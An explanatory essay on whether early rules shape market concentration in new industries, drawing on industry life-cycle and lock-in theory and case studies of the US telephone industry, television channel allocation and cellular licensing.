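# Do early rules shape market structure in emerging technology industries?

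## Two explanations of why industries concentrate

Market structure means how many firms sell in a market, how large each one is, and how easily new ones can enter. Some new industries end up with two or three large firms and others with hundreds of small ones, and the difference affects prices, the pace of invention and how much power any one company holds. Economists have long tried to explain why industries differ in this way.

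The cost explanation is that costs and technology determine market structure, so a market that needs expensive factories or heavy research will have few firms almost whatever governments do. The lock-in explanation is that small early events put an industry on a path that it then stays on. Such events could include early rules, meaning laws, licences, standards, court decisions or government contracts that bind an industry before its leading firms have emerged. Telephones, radio, the internet, biotech medicines and genetically modified seeds all had early rules, while cloud computing had almost none. The dispute has returned with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the firms that build them. Many people argue that governments can safely wait to regulate it because waiting keeps options open, and that argument is stronger if early conditions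 matter little.

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms make most of the sales in a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares. A market with one firm scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with ten equal firms scores 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one firm at 70% and thirty firms at 1% each still scores 4,930. Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

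### Costs and technology

In 1982 the economists Michael Gort and Steven Klepper traced 46 new products from their first sale and found a recurring pattern, known as the industry life cycle. A few producers start, many more enter, the number levels off, most leave in a shakeout, and a small group survives. In Agarwal's (1998) summary of their account, many firms enter because much of the useful knowledge about a new product lies outside the firms that already make it, which gives outsiders something to contribute.

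The American car industry is an extreme example of concentration. Klepper found in *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (2001) that 82 firms entered in 1907 alone and 272 were making cars in 1909, but only 9 were left in 1941, even though the market for cars grew strongly. Ford and General Motors made 38% of the industry's output in 1911, and after 1930 those two and Chrysler made over 80%.

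Klepper's explanation is that larger firms gain more from research. Suppose a firm finds a way to cut the cost of each car by a dollar. The discovery saves $1,000 a year for a firm that builds a thousand cars a year and $1 million for a firm that builds a million, but the research costs both firms the same. Larger firms therefore do more research, their costs fall faster, the market price falls too, and they grow further. Eventually even a capable newcomer cannot make money, and entry stops.

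If this is right, timing matters a great deal. In *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, Klepper counts 11 future leaders among the 105 tyre firms that entered between 1901 and 1911, and 5 among the 406 that entered between 1912 and 1925. In televisions, 7 of the 72 firms that entered from 1946 to 1948 became leaders, compared with 1 of the 84 that entered in the following nine years.

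*The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (Jovanovic and MacDonald, 1994) attributes the tyre shakeout to a single invention rather than a long race. The invention was the Banbury mixer of 1916, a rubber-mixing machine that raised the scale at which a factory was profitable. *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) tests three such theories against the records of cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. According to the Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute profile of Ken Simons, Klepper's co-author, no single event accounts for the shakeouts. Firms left at a roughly constant rate throughout, and their number fell for decades because new firms had stopped entering.

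Simons also reports that governments or courts investigated all four industries over competition, and he concludes that the innovation race drove the concentration in each. He finds that patents lost all their force in cars and part of it in televisions and penicillin, yet invention and the shakeout continued. Strong patents are therefore not necessary for an oligopoly (a market with a few large sellers), though this doesn't show what effect other rules can have.

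Klepper and Simons chose their four industries because the shakeouts were large and the data were available, which limits how far their results generalize. Li (2024), in *Industry Shakeouts after an Innovation Breakthrough*, searched the whole US economy for breakthroughs, identified by sustained jumps in the net entry of firms, and found that shakeouts were the exception. Li's explanation fits Klepper's mechanism rather well, because most breakthroughs of the past forty years came in industries with low returns to scale, where a firm gains little from being big. Klepper's own counterexample is the laser industry, probably because lasers have many separate uses and a firm cannot spread the cost of research for one use over sales for the others. The life cycle is common enough that Beraja and Buera (2025), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, use it as the basis for a theory of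 when to intervene, but an industry with many early entrants does not always have a shakeout.

Sunk costs can limit the number of firms in a market even without innovation. A sunk cost is spending that a firm needs to enter a market and cannot recover if it leaves. Firms enter only if they expect profits to cover this cost, and each extra rival shrinks those profits, so a market of a given size has room for a limited number of firms. *Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019) shows that this holds across a wide range of models. Polo also notes that the cost may come from technology, such as the smallest factory that can be profitable, or from an institution, such as a licence fee. An entrant has to cover the cost in either case.

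Network effects can draw customers to the largest supplier because the product becomes more useful to each user as more people use it, as a telephone does. A newcomer whose network does not connect to the larger one offers fewer people to call, even with better equipment, so customers drift to the larger network. Switching costs, the money, time or data a customer loses by moving to another supplier, make this drift hard to reverse. The strength of these forces depends partly on whether rival networks connect, which a government can require.

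### Small events that last

In 1985 the economic historian Paul David made the best-known case for lock-in, using the typewriter keyboard as his example. He argued that the QWERTY layout was developed in the 1870s partly to keep the type bars from jamming. Later machines did not have that problem, but by then typists had trained on QWERTY, offices bought the machines their typists could use, and new typists learned on the machines that offices had. David cited US Navy tests in which a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak in 1936, did better. Economists call this kind of process path dependent, because its outcome depends on the order of events along the way. Lock-in is a state in which leaving a product, firm or rule is so difficult or expensive that it persists even if a better one exists.

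W. Brian Arthur put the idea into a mathematical model in 1989. In a simple numerical version, two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time, half preferring each. A user gets 10 from the technology they prefer or 6 from the other, plus 1 for every earlier user of the one they pick. While the two have similar numbers of users, everyone picks their favourite. Once A leads by five users, someone who prefers B gets more from A (6 plus 5 beats 10), and so does everyone who comes later. Because users arrive in random order, one technology will eventually gain such a lead, but nobody can predict which. A rule that gave A the first five users would make A the winner by design instead of by chance.

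Both explanations can hold for one industry, such as cars. Klepper attributes the small number of car makers to the research race. He attributes their location to chance, since four of the most successful early entrants happened to be around Detroit and their employees left to found other successful firms nearby.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied to David that the Navy tests were badly designed and that Dvorak himself may have had a hand in them. A 1956 test for the federal government found no advantage in retraining typists on his layout over giving QWERTY typists more practice. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if a much better standard exists, someone can profit by paying people to switch, so seriously harmful lock-in should be rare. They later divided cases of persistence into three kinds: those that harm nobody, those that people regret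 only with hindsight, and those that people could have avoided or could still profitably undo. They thought economists had shown no convincing example of the third kind.

This is a strong reply to the keyboard story, but a weaker objection to the claim about market structure. An early rule can reduce the number of firms in an industry without leaving it with a worse product. An entrepreneur who would profit by moving everyone to something better also cannot do so where the law forbids entry.

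### Five ways a rule can act

1. A rule can cap the number of entrants. A government that grants two licences for a city creates a market with two sellers there, and it stays that way until somebody grants a third.
2. It can add a fixed cost, such as a safety trial, an audit or a fee. A cost that is the same for every firm weighs most on the smallest. Brévignon-Dodin (2009), in *Regulation as an enabler for emerging industries*, finds this complaint in the research on drug approval. She also finds many cases in which clear rules reassured investors and customers, and that enlarges the market.
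3. It can require access or interoperability, the ability of rival firms' products or networks to work together. A newcomer that can reach the incumbent's customers does not have to win them all first.
4. It can choose a standard. Many firms can then make compatible products, but the firm whose design the government picks starts ahead. Brévignon-Dodin also cites work by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner on how users can get stuck on an inferior standard because switching is costly.
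5. It can grant property rights, such as patents, which let the owner exclude rivals or charge them. They can also help a small firm raise money, because it has something to show investors that a larger company cannot simply copy.

Caps and fixed costs tend to reduce the number of firms, while access rules usually increase it. Standards and property rights can do either, depending on their details.

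### A worked example

Take a market in which customers spend the same total, S, whatever the price (unit-elastic demand), and in which identical firms decide how much to produce and let the price adjust (quantity competition). With N firms, the price settles at N/(N−1) times the cost of making one more unit, which means that 1/N of every dollar of sales is margin. Each firm also has 1/N of the sales. So each earns S/N² before it pays its sunk cost, F. Firms enter until that profit only just covers F, which gives

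N = √(S/F)

Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, take this formula from the economist John Sutton, whose work on sunk costs is the basis for much of this field. If S is 10,000 and F is 100, both in millions of dollars, then N is 10 and the HHI is 1,000. If a government then adds a compliance cost of 300, F rises to 400, N falls to 5 and the HHI rises to 2,000.

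| Situation | S | F | Firms | HHI | Price above unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 11% |
| Compliance cost of 300 | 10,000 | 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 25% |
| Same cost, larger market | 40,000 | 400 | 10 | 1,000 | 11% |
| No rule, larger market | 40,000 | 100 | 20 | 500 | 5% |
| Two licences | any | 100 | 2 | 5,000 | 100% |

When the market grows to 40,000, the number of firms returns to ten, although there would be twenty without the rule. The cap of two licences limits the market to two firms at any size. Each licence holder earns 2,500 in the small market and 10,000 in the large one, against a sunk cost of 100, so the holders have more reason to defend the cap as the market grows.

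A market with fewer firms is not necessarily less competitive. Polo shows that fiercer price competition reduces the number of firms a market can support, while a cartel can increase it. An interoperability rule that makes rival products close substitutes could therefore lower both prices and the number of sellers.

Sutton's main contribution was to ask what happens if firms choose their sunk spending, F, themselves. Some of this spending goes on advertising or research that wins customers from rivals, and those customers are worth more in a larger market. If the market grows from 10,000 to 40,000 and firms respond by raising their sunk spending from 100 to 400, the market still holds ten firms. In Polo's simple model, customers choose between firms based on advertising, and a parameter γ measures how strongly they respond to it. Each firm's advertising budget rises in proportion to the market.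 When γ is 1 or less, the number of firms grows without limit as the market does. When γ is above 1, the number of firms never exceeds γ/(γ−1), which is five for a γ of 1.25 and three for a γ of 1.5.

Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Where advertising matters little, as in salt or sugar, large markets can hold many small firms, but in markets for heavily advertised products a few firms keep a substantial share however large the market grows. In a later book, he applied the same reasoning to research spending. Concentration need not hurt customers. In Ford and Stern's simulation, the number of firms falls slowly once the market passes a critical size, but quality rises faster than price.

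A one-off compliance cost looks fairly harmless in all these models because it is fixed, so it becomes negligible relative to either the market or the advertising budgets as S grows. But the models assume that new firms can always enter on equal terms, and Klepper's tyre and television figures suggest that this opportunity ends after a few years. If a rule keeps firms out during those years, later growth may not bring them back, and the timing of a compliance cost would then matter more than its size.

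### Comparisons that can separate the explanations

The number of firms alone cannot show why a market of 40,000 has ten firms instead of twenty. Either 300 in compliance costs or 300 in extra research spending could have kept the other ten out. Separating the two explanations requires a comparison in which the rule changes and the technology stays the same.

The first test is to compare countries. If an industry concentrates to the same degree under different national rules, its costs are the more likely cause. But countries copy each other's rules, and a firm favoured by one country's rules may go on to sell in all of them, which weakens the comparison.

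A before-and-after comparison keeps the country fixed, and economists have used it to study Europe's privacy rules. Its main risk is mistaking the industry's life cycle for an effect of the rule. The number of American car makers began its long fall in 1909, so any law Congress had passed that year would now appear to have caused the decline. The comparison needs a similar industry that the rule did not apply to, or at least data on the trend before the rule.

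Comparisons between parts of one industry are often the most informative, because the rules differ while the customers, the period and much of the technology are the same. They still require some care, because governments rarely assign rules at random and tend to license or supervise the part where they already expect a monopoly.

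## The telephone: competition, regulated monopoly and break-up in the United States

The American telephone industry suits the kinds of comparison described above. Its rules changed several times while the basic service stayed much the same, and local calls, long-distance calls and equipment often came under different rules at the same time.

Two patents gave Alexander Graham Bell's company a legal monopoly until they expired in 1893 and 1894. The Bell companies charged high prices and sold mainly to businesses and wealthy households in cities. Once the patents expired, thousands of independent companies entered the market. According to Purple Motes' *early U.S. telephone competition*, a blog post, the country had 266,000 telephones in January 1894, 89% of them operated by Bell. By January 1908 it had 6.1 million, and Bell's share was 50%. *Historical Perspectives on Competition and Interconnection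 Between Local Exchange Companies* (Gabel and Weiman, 1998) reports that Bell's average price for local service fell from over $70 in 1894 to about $31 in 1910. The number of telephones per person grew by 23.7% a year between 1894 and 1907, compared with 9.7% a year in the previous decade.

Bell's patents kept rivals out until they expired, but the monopoly did not last long afterwards. Congress had fixed the patents' term in advance, so nobody had to win a lawsuit to end them.

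Bell refused to connect its rivals' customers to its own, and many independents did not want a connection either. A town with two companies therefore had two separate networks, an arrangement known as dual service, and a shop that wanted to reach everyone needed two telephones. Mueller (1997), in *Universal Service*, argues that this refusal sped up the spread of the telephone, because each company had to sign up customers and reach new towns before the other did. By 1920, 38.7% of farms had a telephone, compared with about 30% of all households. In Iowa, 86% of farms had one. Gabel and Weiman agree that the companies competed less once they began to connect. A company whose customers can already call everybody has less reason to extend its own network. Interconnection can therefore keep small firms in business while weakening competition between them.

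### The return to monopoly

Theodore Vail became president of AT&T, the parent of the Bell companies, in 1907 and adopted the slogan "one system, one policy, universal service". By universal service he meant that all telephone users should be on a single network. He bought some independent telephone companies and signed connection contracts with others that did not compete with Bell locally. Gabel and Weiman put Bell's own share of telephones at 55% in 1914. Bell and the independents connected to it together had 85% in 1914, up from 63% in 1907.

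Vail's purchases brought antitrust lawsuits and proposals in Congress to nationalize the long-distance lines. AT&T responded on December 19, 1913, with a letter from its vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, to the Attorney General. In the letter, which became known as the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies, and let independents use its long-distance lines.

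The third promise did little for the independents. Mueller points out that it covered only calls between exchanges more than fifty miles apart, while 95% of calls went shorter distances. An independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay ten cents a call on top of the normal charge, at least twice the surcharge that state regulators usually set. Its customers could call Bell customers but could not receive calls from them. Mueller found no evidence that any sizeable independent accepted these terms.

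The ban on purchases had an effect for only a few years. The Justice Department began to approve deals in which Bell and an independent swapped territory. In western New York, for example, Bell took Buffalo and the independents took Rochester and Jamestown. Bell ended up with about as many telephones as before, so its national share hardly changed, but customers in all three cities lost their choice of company. National shares understate concentration because people bought telephone service locally. Los Angeles had two companies of nearly equal size in 1916, which gives an HHI of about 5,000. After they merged in 1917, the HHI was 10,000.

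In 1921 Congress removed the remaining obstacle with the Willis-Graham Act, which let competing telephone companies merge with the approval of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Dual service disappeared by the mid-1920s. King (1922), in *Telephones*, estimated that AT&T controlled about four-fifths of the country's telephone business. The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to regulate interstate service but did not change this structure. Bell had 83% of telephones in 1939, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*.

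### Was it a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. If telephone service was one, costs had already determined the market's structure, and regulators merely recognized it.

Mueller notes that the cost per customer rose as early telephone exchanges grew, and that regulators usually allowed higher rates to cover it. The increase fits badly with the usual form of this argument, that bigger networks are cheaper to run. Costs rose because a switchboard had to be able to join any pair of customers, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of customers. An exchange with 100 customers has 4,950 possible pairs, and one with 200 has 19,900. Later statistical studies of AT&T's costs disagreed about whether it had economies of scale. The evidence for them was clearest in long-distance transmission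 and weakest in local service.

The argument is much stronger when it concerns what customers pay. With two unconnected networks, a customer who wants to reach everyone needs two subscriptions, and a single network of any size removes the need for the second. Buffalo and Jamestown provide good evidence that customers favored the larger network. The Federal Telephone Company, an independent, served both cities. In Buffalo, where Bell had nearly three times as many subscribers, Federal kept losing customers even though it advertised, charged low rates and installed automatic switching. In Jamestown, Federal was the larger network and its share grew, as Arthur's model would predict.

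Voters also wanted a single system. In 1917, 63% of Kentucky's voters chose to drop the state constitution's ban on mergers between competing telephone companies.

Customers wanted one network, but it did not need to have one owner. In a 1915 referendum, Los Angeles voted by 63,194 to 14,921 to make its two telephone companies connect. The city's engineer, James Barker, had already advised against it. He estimated that a switching center between the two networks would cost $400,000 to build and at least $500,000 a year to run, about a third of the companies' combined revenue. His estimate is the best evidence that connection was impractical in a large city, although part of the cost came from the networks having developed separately, with different switches and voltages. An early rule on technical standards would probably have made connection cheaper. Instead of connecting the networks, the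 city used the expiry of Bell's franchise, its permission to operate there, to force a merger.

State regulators also blocked entry where it still seemed viable. In 1902 only one state had an agency with authority over telephone companies, and by 1913, 39 did. Ohio's commission rejected a company that wanted to serve the village of New Washington at lower rates than the existing one, even though the village government supported it. Costs alone had not ruled out a second company there, since one had applied to enter. Dual service survived in about 1,000 places after the First World War, including twelve major cities.

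Bell's own conduct mattered as well. Weiman and Levin (1994), in *Preying for Monopoly?*, found that Southern Bell, the Bell company in the Southeast, priced below cost where rivals entered, which deprived them of the cash to expand. It also built long-distance lines ahead of demand to isolate independents in smaller towns. Many independents then had to merge with it on terms that suited Bell.

Mueller's figures for cities of more than 5,000 people show that dual service peaked at 483 cities in 1904, slipped to 443 by 1910 and fell to 310 by the start of 1913, before the Kingsbury Commitment. The decline therefore began without federal help, but it was steepest during Vail's purchases and the spread of state commissions, so the timing does not settle the dispute.

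Wallsten (2007), in *Telecommunications Regulation in U.S. States*, compared the states using the telephone censuses of 1902, 1907 and 1912. A state that had regulated telephones for ten years had about 0.03 fewer telephones per person than would otherwise be expected, a large gap when the national average was about 0.06. States that required a regulator's approval for mergers had about 0.03 more. Wallsten controlled for fixed differences between states, but with only three census years he cannot rule out that regulators appeared where growth was about to slow anyway. The results suggest that a regulator's specific powers mattered more than whether a state had a regulator.

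Evidence from other countries does not settle the question either. Most had a state telephone monopoly for much of the twentieth century, but the reason may have been that one firm could provide service at lower cost, or only that governments liked to own telephone networks. Wallsten's earlier work on Europe found that, around 1900, countries with competing private companies had more telephones and lower prices than those with state monopolies.

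The natural monopoly argument is weakest for equipment. Two people can talk on telephones from different makers, and Gabel and Weiman note that independent manufacturers often matched Bell's quality. Yet by 1956 Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary, had over 90% of the market for telecommunications equipment. The Bell operating companies, which served most of the country, bought all their equipment from it. Each town would probably have had one network under any rules, but the single owner, the closed entry and the equipment monopoly resulted much more from policy and Bell's conduct.

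### Freeing Bell's patents in 1956

In 1949 the federal government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. By then AT&T was hard to challenge because the military relied on its research arm, Bell Labs. The Defense Department helped get the case suspended during the Korean War and later told the Attorney General that a separation would harm the national interest. The 1956 consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order, left AT&T intact and largely followed terms the company had proposed in 1954. The decree required AT&T to license its existing patents without royalties, except to three large companies that already had exchange agreements with it, and limited it to the telecommunications business.

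The decree freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) used the decree to measure what happens when a dominant firm loses control of its patents. They matched each Bell patent published before the lawsuit with patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. This gave 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 comparison patents. Inventors must cite the patents they build on, even when those patents are free to use, so the researchers used citations from other companies to measure follow-on invention.

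The two groups of patents received similar numbers of citations from 1949 to 1954. Bell's patents received more from 1955, after AT&T had offered the licences, until around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. Over the first five years, citations from other companies were 17% higher than they would otherwise have been, with an increase of 32% among start-ups and individual inventors and about 6% among large, older companies. Citations are a noisy measure because patent examiners add some of them, but the close match before 1955 makes the result fairly convincing.

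All of the increase came from outside telecommunications, even though 42% of Bell's patents belonged to that industry. Anyone could now make Bell's equipment, but the Bell operating companies still bought only from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by other companies. Patents had not been the main barrier to entry in this market, so removing that barrier made little difference.

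The decree did far more for other industries. Bell Labs had invented the transistor in 1947, and the decree opened that technology to other companies and barred Bell from competing with them in selling semiconductors. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, said that the antitrust case allowed the independent semiconductor industry to get started. The decree was an ex post intervention in telephones, because that industry had already concentrated, but it was close to an ex ante one in semiconductors, where the industry was still forming.

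### Carterfone and the break-up

The equipment monopoly weakened when the FCC changed the rules on connecting equipment to the network. Thomas Carter sold the Carterfone, a cradle for a telephone handset that let people on two-way radios talk over the telephone network. AT&T prohibited customers from attaching equipment it had not supplied. In 1968 the FCC struck down the ban and allowed any device that did not harm the network. AT&T then required customers to put a protective device, supplied by Bell, between the network and rivals' equipment, and the FCC took until the late 1970s to replace this requirement with a simple registration scheme. After that, customers could buy a telephone from any maker and plug it in.

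*Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (Farrell and Weiser, 2003) describes a wider change in the 1970s, when the FCC and the courts moved from supporting a single network to protecting open connections between its parts. The change included the FCC's Computer Inquiries, which set rules for data services over telephone lines. Microwave radio also helped by making long-distance links cheaper to build, and a small company called MCI used it to sell service between Chicago and St. Louis.

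In the years before its break-up, AT&T still looked much as it had in the 1920s. *Time* magazine put its share at about 82% of American telephones and counted 1,618 independent companies sharing the rest. The Justice Department sued again in 1974, AT&T settled in 1982, and the break-up took effect on January 1, 1984. *American Heritage* puts AT&T's assets the day before at $150 billion, more than those of General Motors, Ford, General Electric, IBM, Xerox and Coca-Cola combined.

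The settlement separated the parts of the industry where competition seemed possible from local service, where it did not. AT&T kept long-distance service and equipment, while its local companies became seven independent regional companies. These had to give every long-distance company a connection as good as AT&T's. By the FCC's count, AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to about half in the mid-1990s.

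Local service stayed close to a monopoly. If costs explained the outcome, we would expect the reverse, because economies of scale were clearest in long distance and weakest in local service. The rules fit the result better, since long-distance rivals were guaranteed a connection to every customer, while many states still prevented a second local company from operating.

### The duty to lease

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to open local service to competition as well. It overrode state bans on local competition and required the established companies to connect with entrants and to lease them parts of their networks at regulated prices. An entrant could rent the wire into a customer's home instead of building its own.

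By the FCC's count, entrants' share of local lines rose from about 4% at the end of 1999 to about 19% in mid-2005. Covad, NorthPoint and Rhythms tried to sell high-speed internet access across the country over leased copper lines. All three filed for bankruptcy in 2001, and only Covad survived. The established companies challenged the leasing rules in court. The court sent the rules back to the FCC in 2002 and struck down important parts of them in 2004. The FCC then ended the duty to lease switching, which many entrants relied on to serve households.

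Economists still disagree about whether such rules are wise. A leasing duty lowers the cost of entry but may discourage investment, because an established company must share what it builds and an entrant can rent instead of building. Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, looked for this effect in ten years of data on more than 70 telephone companies in 20 European Union countries. They scored each country on five legal measures that made access easier, such as a duty to lease the full line into a customer's home.

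In their estimates, the average tightening in the older member states between 1997 and 2002 would cut the established companies' infrastructure by 47% in the long run and raise the entrants' by 96%. Because entrants started with much less, total infrastructure would fall by about €16.4 billion across the EU, or nearly 23% of the stock. They also found that regulators gave entrants easier access after established companies had invested more. A company that expects this has a reason to invest less.

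The estimate deserves some caution. Deutsche Telekom, Germany's established telephone company, funded the research. A simple comparison found no significant effect of access rules on investment, and the negative effect appeared only after Grajek and Röller corrected for regulators' responses to investment. They made this correction using each government's politics and the rules in similar countries. The method is reasonable, but it assumes that those factors have no direct effect on investment. They also stress that they measured investment, not prices or the overall benefit to customers.

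Shelanski (2000), in *Competition and Deployment of New Technology in U.S. Telecommunications*, studied ten technologies and found that American telephone companies adopted them faster in more competitive markets. He warns that this correlation may reflect other differences between the markets. The two findings are compatible, since rivals with their own networks may push each other to invest while rivals that rent from each other do not. The independents of the 1890s had to build their own networks, but they faced a company that had neglected most of the country. The entrants of 1996 faced companies that already had a line into almost every home, and building a second one was far more expensive.

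### How long the settlement lasted

The break-up came sixty-three years after the Willis-Graham Act, and Congress opened local service everywhere seventy-five years after the Act. Bell's patent monopoly had ended on schedule in less than two decades, but the later monopoly had no end date. The franchises, merger approvals and entry bans behind it stayed in force until someone overturned them.

Overturning them was slow and expensive. The 1949 lawsuit took seven years and left the company intact. The 1974 lawsuit took eight years to settle, and the settlement took two more to carry out. The fight over the leasing rules lasted almost another decade. Parts of the old structure then came back. SBC, one of the seven regional companies, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. By the end of 2006, mergers had reduced the seven to three. Local competition eventually grew, but much of it came from cable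 companies with their own wires and from mobile networks, whose operators held separate licences from the FCC.

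## Radio spectrum: television channels and mobile phone licences

A telephone company could challenge Bell by stringing its own wires, but a television station or mobile phone network needs radio frequencies. Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so governments decide who may transmit. The number of licences limits the number of firms however large the market grows, as in the two-licence example earlier. In both television and mobile phones, the US government first set a low limit and later relaxed it, which gives some idea of how many firms the market could have supported.

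### Three channels and three networks

American television started on twelve VHF (very high frequency) channels, numbered 2 to 13. Interference proved worse than the FCC had expected, and in September 1948 the FCC stopped processing applications for 420 proposed stations. It expected the freeze to last a few months, but the freeze got caught up in a dispute over colour television and lasted three and a half years. The 37 stations already on the air and the 86 with building permits could carry on. This helped NBC and CBS, which already had close ties with station owners from radio.

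The FCC ended the freeze in April 1952 with its Sixth Report and Order, which assigned specific channels to each city on its list and opened 70 new channels in the UHF (ultra high frequency) band. By then Americans owned over 17 million sets that could receive only VHF, according to TV Technology's *Fifty Years Of UHF TV*. These sets needed a converter to receive UHF stations, and few people bought one if their city already had VHF stations. UHF stations therefore had small audiences and little advertising. CBS had argued since 1949 against mixing the two bands in one area, but the FCC mixed them anyway. Connecticut and Rhode Island, for instance, received thirteen UHF stations and four VHF ones, as Judge Prettyman noted in a 1958 court ruling.

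Most cities ended up with three good channels or fewer. The FCC wanted as many communities as possible to have their own station, and a channel given to a small city was not available to a large one nearby. Detroit, the country's fifth-largest metropolitan area, got three VHF channels. Its Board of Education asked for a fourth, for non-commercial use. The FCC refused because it would have had to take that channel from Toledo and move another out of Flint, according to the text of the order in the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting (1952).

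DuMont, a television manufacturer that ran the fourth national network, had proposed a plan with more VHF channels in the largest cities than the FCC's plan. The FCC replied that most communities would get the same number of channels under either plan. This was a weak answer to DuMont's complaint, because the plans differed in the large cities, where a network earned most of its money.

A network sells national audiences to advertisers, so it needs a station in nearly every large city. In a city with three good channels, NBC and CBS usually took two, and ABC and DuMont competed for the third. In a city with two, ABC and DuMont often had to settle for a UHF station or for spare hours on a station that mainly carried another network. A fourth channel in New York or Los Angeles did not help much if Detroit did not have one too. The shortage of good channels in individual cities therefore limited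 the number of national networks.

ABC survived this period with money from its 1953 merger with United Paramount Theatres, a cinema chain. DuMont had neither a cinema chain nor a radio network to cover its losses, and it stopped regular network programming in 1955. Around the same time, a report for the Senate Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce used the FCC's financial data to argue that two networks had a "stranglehold" on the industry.

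DuMont might have failed under any plan, since it was short of money and even ABC struggled for years. But any other fourth network would have faced the same shortage of channels, and none established itself for the next thirty years. A market split equally among three networks has an HHI of 3,333.

The limit loosened slowly. In 1962 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to build UHF reception into new sets from 1964. Cable television then removed most of UHF's remaining handicap by delivering UHF and VHF stations with the same picture quality. Fox started a fourth network in 1986, partly with stations in New York and Washington that DuMont had founded. Fox's success suggests that costs alone would not have kept the number of networks at three for so long. It does not prove that four networks could have made money in 1955, because the advertising market was much smaller then.

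### What the cellular delay cost

A cellular network divides a city into small areas, each with its own antenna, so that many callers can use the same frequencies at once. Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier* traces public discussion of the idea to 1945. The FCC opened an inquiry into new spectrum for mobile telephones in 1968. Hausman's *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997) dates workable cellular technology to the early 1970s, but American service began only in 1983, in Chicago. Japan and Scandinavia started earlier, with technology that AT&T's Bell Labs had invented.

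The FCC changed its mind more than once about who should provide cellular service. AT&T argued that a single network would use the spectrum most efficiently. Potential rivals wanted the FCC to exclude AT&T, because cellular phones might one day compete with AT&T's local telephone monopoly. In the early 1980s, the FCC settled on two licences per area.

Hausman estimated how much customers lost from the delay. He used prices and subscriber numbers from the 30 largest metropolitan areas between 1989 and 1993, and found that a 10% rise in price cut the number of subscribers by about 5%. Customers who would have paid more than the going price gained the difference, which he estimated at $31 billion to $50 billion a year in total. He also estimated that customers would have gained $33.5 billion in 1983 if the service had already existed for ten years and prices had been 50% higher than in 1994,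 or $16.7 billion if demand had been half as large. He put the loss from the whole delay at close to $100 billion. An earlier study by Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley reached a similar total of more than $86 billion, according to Kwerel and Williams in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum*.

These figures are probably too high. In a published comment on Hausman's paper, the economist Ariel Pakes objected that the method depends on demand at prices nobody had observed, though he found the lower estimates, around $20 billion a year, believable. Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, pointed out that a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so a 50% premium was far too low for the earlier period. Rosston's objection is more serious, because few people would have bought a phone in the mid-1970s at 1983 prices or above. Even a quarter of Hausman's total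 would be $25 billion, however, and Pakes complained that the FCC had no procedure for weighing such a loss against the reasons for delay.

Where the law bans a service until the regulator grants a licence, delaying the decision prolongs the ban. But delay in cellular licensing had the benefit of producing two firms instead of one. Rosston noted that the FCC's decisions of 1974 and 1975 would have given all the spectrum to a single operator.

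The second firm may not have helped customers much. Britain also licensed two mobile operators, and its prices did not fall in cash terms from the mid-1980s until two more firms entered in 1993 and 1994. Digital technology arrived at about the same time, so the new firms may not have caused all of the fall in prices.

### Two licences, then auctions

The FCC reserved one licence in each area for the local telephone company, usually a Bell company, and gave the other to an outsider. Outsiders filed 141 applications for the 30 largest markets, according to an FCC paper on licence prices. The FCC had planned to compare applicants in hearings, but hearings were likely to be so slow that it encouraged applicants to form partnerships instead. It used lotteries for smaller areas.

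The telephone companies usually started a year or two ahead. Hausman found that this head start did no lasting harm to competition, because the outsiders could resell the telephone company's service under their own names until their networks were ready. By 1996 the outsider had more subscribers in many areas. Early entrants in the tyre and television industries that Klepper studied kept their advantage, but they did not have to share their factories with rivals.

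The number of subscribers grew from under 100,000 in 1984 to about 7.6 million in 1991, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor, but each area still had two networks. Congress authorized auctions in 1993, and the FCC used them to sell licences for a new digital service. It also capped how much spectrum one company could hold in an area, so the existing operators could not buy it all. By 2000, most Americans could choose among at least five networks.

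| Period | US licensing rule | Networks in a typical large city |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1983 | No cellular licences | 0 |
| 1983 to mid-1990s | Two licences per area | 2 |
| Around 2000 | Auctions with a cap on each firm's spectrum | 5 or more |
| Since 2020 | Auctions, with mergers approved case by case | 3 |

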